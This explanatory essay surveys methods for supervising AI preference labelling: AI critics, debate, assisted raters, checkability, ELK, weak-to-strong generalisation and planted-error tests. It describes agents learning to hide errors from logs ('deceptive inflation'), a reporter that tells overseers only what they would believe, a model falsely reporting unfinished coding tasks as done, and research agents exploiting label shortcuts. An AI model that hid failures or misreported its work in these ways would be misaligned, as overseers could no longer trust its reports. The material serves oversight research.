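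CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the relevant software library. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

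The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them produced critiques about as thorough as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They mainly filtered the model's comments, deleting them often and adding new ones less often.

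The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

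The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first group contained only answers in which the critic had reported a fault, and the critique may have persuaded some raters of a problem that was not serious. The study also did not test whether labels made with the critic's help produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues warn that they might not, because critics could remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones.

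### Debates in front of a human judge

A critic can leave out an important fault or invent one. Debate is meant to prevent both by having two advisers argue opposite sides, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. It favours the truth if refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Two debaters who could read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

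| Advisers | Judges' accuracy after a debate | Judges' accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Most of the human debaters belonged to a university debating team. Judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing only about 3.5% of each story in quotations. In half of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them. An opposing debater could have supplied it. Debate had no advantage with AI advisers (the difference between 78% and 80% could be chance), possibly because GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and argued poorly for wrong answers.

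Better AI advisers could change that result. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues with language models of different strengths. As a single adviser became stronger, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate. Debate gave better results than a single adviser.

Both experiments made the single adviser unusually unreliable. If an adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be right only 50% of the time. An ordinary assistant gives the answer it rates as most likely, so if it is right 75% of the time, a judge who copies it will be too. To be worth the extra effort, debate has to beat that figure as well.

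Recchia and colleagues tested people against this harder standard. They asked 192 participants questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants scored about 55% on their own and 71% after talking to an AI model that was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be chance. But when the model's own answer was wrong, the people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate.

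Other recent results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing one AI adviser. Both those who accepted the scientific consensus and those who doubted it benefited, the first group more. In the Google DeepMind study, raters who saw the AI argue for both verdicts on a sentence did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters. They may have ignored the arguments, because they had twice as much text to read as any other group and the model had not been trained to argue both sides.

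For preference labels, debate seems most useful when a good reply depends on a short piece of evidence the rater can verify. One debater might defend Answer B by pointing out that patients take some medicines several hours apart. The other could quote the measurement from the trial, and the rater could open the source to check it. If both debaters cited conflicting studies that the rater could not interpret, the rater might again favor whichever debater sounded more confident.

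### Research that begins from the AI's answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether it is safe to show raters a verdict if they then have time to check it. The 106 freelancers who took part answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

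Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, while the model's own answers were right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. On average, participants' research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who confirms several minor claims in an explanation may come to trust its conclusion, even though the conclusion depends on a different claim.

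Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, from 50% to about 90%, and the best two beat all 106 assisted participants. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the model's answer raised weak researchers' scores and lowered strong researchers' scores. A developer who had shown everyone the model's answers would not have discovered the two best researchers.

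### When an assisted label is still a human judgement

Developers often collect human labels to find errors that an AI would miss. When raters have an AI assistant, their labels can do this only if they would reject the assistant's verdict when it is wrong. If they copy the verdict, the developer pays for several human labels but gets copies of one AI judgment, and voting cannot remove the errors those copies share.

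Even if only a minority of raters copy an assistant's verdict, they can reverse the majority. Suppose 70% of unaided raters would correctly reject a false claim, but an assistant marks the claim as true and 30% of raters accept that without checking. Only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of raters now reject the claim, so with enough raters the majority will be wrong.

Something close to this happened in the Google DeepMind experiment. When the AI was wrong, showing raters its reasoning and verdict cut the share of correct ratings from 61.5% to about 45%, which means about a quarter of the right judgements became wrong. When the AI was right, showing them the same information corrected about half of the wrong judgements. Raters therefore used some judgement of their own, but not enough to keep most ratings correct, on average, for the sentences the AI got wrong.

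If raters record their opinion before they see the assistant's, researchers can see whether they copy it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with 12 experts who graded 12 teaching videos. The experts first scored each video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts missed the mistake and the AI found it, so an assistant can correct an error that every human rater shares.

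After seeing the AI's scores, the experts agreed with one another more (0.50, up from 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI helped, but experts would also agree more if they had moved towards the same wrong score. Accuracy improved when measured against reference scores set by a researcher who had read the AI's comments, but it improved less against references based only on the experts' original scores. The study also had no group that re-graded the videos without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from grading them a second time.

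The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, which tests copying more directly. Experts disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They seldom changed their own scores in either case, perhaps because they had already committed to them. Writing down an opinion first may therefore protect independent judgement, but it may also prevent some useful corrections.

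A developer could apply the same test to preference labels. Raters would judge some pairs unaided and others with an assistant that was sometimes deliberately wrong, and the developer would compare their accuracy on the planted mistakes. This would measure how much raters over-rely on the assistant for each kind of question. It would also show whether quotations are safer than verdicts for the developer's own raters.

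Like other test questions, planted errors cannot reveal a mistake that the developer also makes. The assistant may have learned from the same web pages as the model that wrote Answer B, and its searches may return those pages.

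## Answers that the rater cannot check

Evidence, assistants and experts let raters check more answers, but raters still can't check some. Suppose two models are asked whether a small glass of grapefruit juice on Sundays is safe for a seventy-year-old woman on a low dose of simvastatin. They give opposite answers in the same measured tone, both with genuine sources. The right answer depends partly on an enzyme in her intestine that nobody has measured, but the rater still has to choose between the two answers.

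### Why the labels cannot favour the truth

The argument that more careful labelling won't help here has five steps:

1. A label can depend only on what the rater sees, already believes and can work out in the time available.
2. On some questions, all of that would be the same whichever answer were true.
3. The rater would then choose the same way in either case, so the labels can favour the truth only if some visible cue happens to accompany it.
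4. More labels from raters in the same position measure that choice more precisely but don't change it.
5. Training then strengthens whatever decided the choice.

Suppose 70% of raters choose "safe" for the woman's question. They see the same information whether or not the juice is safe for her, so 70% of the labels are right if it is and 30% if it isn't. Asking raters to predict one another's votes wouldn't help, because that method needs a minority who know something relevant to the answer.

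Raters can still benefit from knowing how such cases usually turn out. If the juice is harmless for 80% of women like her, raters who always choose "safe" will be right 80% of the time, but wrong about every woman in the other 20%. Some of those women may mention a second medicine whose importance the raters don't recognise. Training on the raters' choices would teach the model to reassure these women too, even if the model could have spotted the danger.

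The argument applies to particular raters and pairs. It fails if someone can make the true and false answers look different to the rater, or if a model that learned from other questions still gets these right.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the argument into mathematics for an AI agent whose rater sees only part of its work. What really happened is a sequence of events s with a true value G(s). The rater sees only a record o, such as a log file, and holds a belief B(s | o) about how likely each possible sequence is, given that record. They judge the record by the average value of the sequences that could lie behind it:

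apparent value of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Choices between two records then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones. If each sequence always produces the same record, standard RLHF learns the apparent value even with unlimited comparisons, so training favours whatever looks best to the rater.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point to the user. The agent can then try to install a second package, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also keep error messages out of the log, which subtracts one more point if it hides a failure. Suppose the second installation works half the time.

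If a hidden attempt fails, the log shows only the driver, just as it would if the agent had never tried the second package. Suppose a rater who sees this log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, worth −5 in total, and an 80% chance that the agent stopped after the driver, worth 1. The rater would value the log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. A failure that the agent logs openly is worth −4, and the rater would value it correctly. A rater comparing the two failures would prefer the hidden one 98% of the time, but only 27% of the time if they knew what had happened.

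| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Tries the second package and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second package and hides errors | 3.0 | 5.4 |

Training would teach this agent to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The rater would prefer the open log only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

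Such a suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose the second package installs only 10% of the time, so the agent does best to stop after the driver. If the rater thinks a short log means a hidden failure with 90% probability, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. Trying the second package with full logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5. Training would therefore favour the attempt, because the full log shows that the agent hid nothing. The paper calls this overjustification. It also proves that when the behaviour rated highest under RLHF is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour is not rated highest, the one rated highest must show at least one of these two faults.

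If raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, they would correctly infer what a silent log leaves out, and the gap between apparent and true value would close. Real raters' expectations are much less reliable. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a human study in which changing only what people believed about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

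A developer who knew the raters' beliefs could try to correct for them. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of their examples. The correction led to the best behaviour in three versions, while standard RLHF did so in none, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the version where the correction failed, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had been ready to hide errors. The labels could determine only an average of the rewards for those two outcomes, so a reward model could fit every label and still give a huge reward for being ready to hide errors.

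These are toy examples, but real agents do misreport failures. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. That figure doesn't show that partial observation in training caused the false reports.

### Two models that fit the same labels

A developer might instead ask the model directly, since it may have information that the rater lacks. The developer could train it to share this information by rewarding honest answers to questions that raters can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might not work.

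"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video for such a plan accurately, the system must have represented the theft somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a component, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train it only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

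Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The first, which the paper calls a direct translator, puts the system's own picture of events into words. The second, a human simulator, answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. People are right about the training scenes, so both reporters give the same answers there and training scores them equally. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the camera, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

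Labelling mistakes make this worse. Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions and people answer 20 of them wrongly. The human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 980, so training favours the simulator. Better labelling removes this disadvantage. But even with perfect labels on checkable questions, the two reporters score equally, so something else has to make training favour the direct translator.

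Labels from a person with more access could help. If a trusted employee secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the scene, a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer will get the label wrong. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough viewer, who checks for every trick the employee might have thought of, will still get it right. That reporter would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding, which no employee could have used.

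Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, because a human simulator would ignore much of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a viewer would find believable, so its answers would vary without becoming more truthful.

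Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable case in which a training method fails. They therefore show that a human simulator could emerge, but not how often one would. To find that out, researchers have to test how models generalise.

### When checking is easier than answering

Many hard questions have answers that are easy to check, which limits how often true and false answers look alike to a rater. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. A rater can also run a program they could not have written, or find a quotation in a document they would not have thought to open. In each case, a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm a correct answer, and no such evidence exists for a wrong one.

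This advantage shrinks when the claim is that something does not exist. To confirm by hand that 8,053 has no factors other than 1 and itself, a rater would have to divide it by all 24 primes up to 89. Claims that two drugs don't interact, that a program has no security hole or that a summary leaves out nothing important have the same form. One counterexample refutes them, but failing to find one in three minutes proves little. Similarly, running a program shows only what happens on the inputs the rater tries.

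Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts reliably agree on, from fuzzy ones, which don't. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. People immediately recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones that people also systematically misjudge.

Time and expertise do not always fix such judgements. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They had decades to think about it, and polling more of them would have produced the same answer. The experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Where experiments are quick and safe, they can correct errors that a whole field shares, but a rater choosing between two answers usually has no experiment to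 run.

### Splitting a hard question into parts

A rater who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts. The question about the Sunday glass of juice divides into at least four:

- Does grapefruit juice block the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin?
- How long does the effect last?
- How much does one ordinary glass raise the amount of drug in the blood?
- Do those results apply to a seventy-year-old on a low dose who drinks one small glass a week?

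A patient rater can answer the first question from the FDA's advice, and the second and third well enough from published trials. The fourth still requires judgement and contains most of the original difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in AI safety research, their main subject. Someone who wants to know whether a new model is safe can easily check that an experiment on an older model ran correctly, but must still judge how much the result implies about the new one. Splitting a question helps if each remaining judgement is easier than the original, but the researchers consider it unknown how often that is true.

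The rater also has to combine the parts. Suppose three studies each make it four times as likely that the juice is safe for the woman, and the rater started at even odds. If the studies are independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98%. If all three rely on the same assumption about how older people absorb the drug, the combined odds may be little better than 4 to 1, or 80%. A rater who treated them as independent would then be far too confident, even if each study was sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and other existing methods for splitting up questions don't handle this well. They expect the problem to grow when AI agents do the research, because copies of one model share their training and so many of their blind spots.

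Christiano and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. Even if AI assistants could explain to people everything that ordinary research can discover, training might find useful patterns faster than research could explain them. A future model might predict how a drug will affect a patient although nobody, including the assistants, could break the prediction into steps for a rater to check. This is again a worst case, and nobody has measured how much of what current models have learned fits this description.

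### Training on questions that raters can check

A developer could leave the uncheckable questions unlabelled, train on the others and hope that the model carries its honesty over. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published an influential early test of a related hope at OpenAI. They used a small model in place of the human rater. After training it on correct labels, they had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on the results. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovered:

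(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

A model can learn to do better than the labels it trains on. If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels but would score 90% with correct ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that encouraged confident predictions.

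The results were much weaker for reward modelling, the task closest to preference labelling. Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may have been too easy for two reasons. GPT-4 had probably not learned to imitate a small model's mistakes, but future models may imitate human mistakes more easily because they will have read a great deal about how people think and go wrong. GPT-4 had also read human writing on similar tasks, but there may be no correct answers to read for questions beyond human ability.

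In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions with correct labels and tested them on hard ones, for example training on high-school science and testing on college science. Measured against the same model without any training, easy data usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard data gave. When labels on hard questions contained more errors or cost more, easy data could produce the better model. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should buy accurate labels on checkable questions before doubtful ones on hard questions.

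The benefit may fall when the test questions are much harder than the training questions, as Hase and colleagues noted. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined this more closely in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of AI models, sorted each dataset into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels, and when the gap was wide, the model sometimes did worse than it had without training.

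The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues mostly defined difficulty by human standards, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these standards have little to do with what is difficult for models. Questions that are easy for people probably include many that are hard for models, which could explain why they make good training data. The relevant limit for a labelling project is what people can check, but every "hard" question in both studies had a known answer, so neither could test questions that nobody can answer.

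More recent experiments have looked for cases where the hope fails. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use labels on an easier task or no labels at all. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one solution at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were true, but nearly all tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the truth.

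The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Training on an easy task did work well in one case. A simple classifier trained only on comparisons of numbers, using the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter model, ranked a safe set of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% when it used an 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, so their results don't directly contradict those of Burns and colleagues.

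AI agents have since improved on the original weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days inventing and testing training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the best method recovered 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong model, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent a week adjusting earlier methods. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding.

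The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on labels that the researchers already had. No such score exists for questions that nobody can check. The chat labels were also human preferences, mostly from the HelpSteer datasets, so an agent could recover them without recovering the truth. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also sometimes found shortcuts that predicted the label without checking the answer. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on the coding problems, they worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right.

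Other work suggests that weak labels still limit the strong model. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's performance and finds that they come mainly from the weak labeller's quality and the training objective. It advises against training the strong model for so long that it fits the labeller's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026), which studies how to decide which weak labels to trust, notes that in earlier work, models trained on weak labels still performed worse than models trained on correct ones. Models can generalise beyond their raters, but developers can't yet predict when they will.

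### Letting a program check the proof

For some questions, a program can replace the rater. Lean is a language in which people or AI models write mathematical statements and proofs as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. A rater might miss a gap in a long, convincing proof, but Lean would reject the proof.

Suppose an AI model writes a proof, hundreds of pages long, that two four-dimensional spaces can be matched continuously but not smoothly. Few people could judge the proof by reading it, and no number of preference labels from ordinary raters would show that it was correct. If the proof checker Lean accepts it, nobody has to read it to know every step is valid.

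People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. Here, that depends on the definitions of the two spaces, of a continuous match and of a smooth match. If the definition of a smooth match were too strict, it would exclude matches that mathematicians accept, and Lean could then certify a much less interesting theorem under the same name. Reviewers also have to look for assumptions added without proof. These are much smaller jobs than checking the whole argument, but no mechanical check would catch a mistake in them.

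If a developer uses such checks as a reward, people need to set the statement before the model starts on the proof. A model rewarded for proving any statement could learn to choose easy ones, or to word a hard one so that it becomes easy.

The method doesn't extend far into medicine. A program could check the arithmetic in the simvastatin trial, but nobody can define "safe for her" formally enough to start a proof. Software falls somewhere in between, because a program can prove that code meets a specification, but people have to decide whether the specification covers everything they care about.

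### Finding out that raters have passed their limit

Neither confidence nor agreement would warn a developer that raters can no longer tell right from wrong. Three other methods could.

The quickest way to find out which answers raters can't check is to plant errors. The developer takes answers that are known to be correct, makes a copy of each with one mistake in it, and asks raters to choose between the two. Raters who are guessing will usually get between 40 and 60 out of 100 right. A score in that range suggests that they can't see this kind of mistake, and a lower one suggests that something leads them to prefer the wrong answer. Running the test separately for each subject and level of difficulty would show roughly where raters stop being able to spot mistakes.

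Planted errors also let the developer estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose raters find 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, along with 12 of the model's own errors. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the model made about 12/0.6 = 20 errors and the raters missed eight. After RLHF, this estimate is probably too low, because training leaves behind the errors that raters tend to miss. The developer can make the test more realistic by having a model plant the errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one AI agent hides mistakes in a collection of research papers and a team of reviewers tries to find them with AI help.

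Outcomes that become known later can reveal errors that the raters and the developer share. Before the simvastatin trial was published in 2000, a researcher could have asked raters to choose between predictions of how long grapefruit juice affects the drug, then compared their choices with the trial's blood measurements. To avoid the wait, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research that is too recent for the model to have seen. The raters must not have seen it either.

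Outcomes are less useful for individual advice. Suppose the Sunday juice raises the woman's yearly risk of serious muscle damage from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. She will almost certainly be fine whichever answer she follows, so her good health is weak evidence of which was right, and researchers would need to follow many thousands of patients to find out. Some outcomes are also too dangerous to wait for. Nobody can safely release a potentially harmful AI system just to learn whether the raters who approved it were right.

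The third method is to have people with more time or better access to the evidence judge a random sample of the same pairs. For the software agent, they would see the full error output instead of the log. For a medical answer, they might have two hours, a research library and the patient's records. They should not see the original verdicts, which could influence them. The sample should include pairs on which the first raters all agreed, since those raters may all have made the same mistake.

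Some verdicts will change just because people are inconsistent, so the developer also needs a second group that works under the original conditions. If that group reverses 10% of the labels and the better-equipped group reverses 30%, the extra time and access probably account for most of the difference. Lang and colleagues suggest also using such expensive judgements in training, by combining a few of them with many cheap ones.

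The developer can also vary how much time raters get. If verdicts keep changing between twenty minutes and two hours, a three-minute label on that kind of question deserves little trust. If they stop changing after twenty minutes, the raters may have reached the truth, or they may have run out of things to check. Planted errors in the two-hour batch can help tell these cases apart. Verdicts about the woman and her Sunday glass of juice might settle quickly for the second reason, because even two hours in a library would not reveal how much of the enzyme she has.
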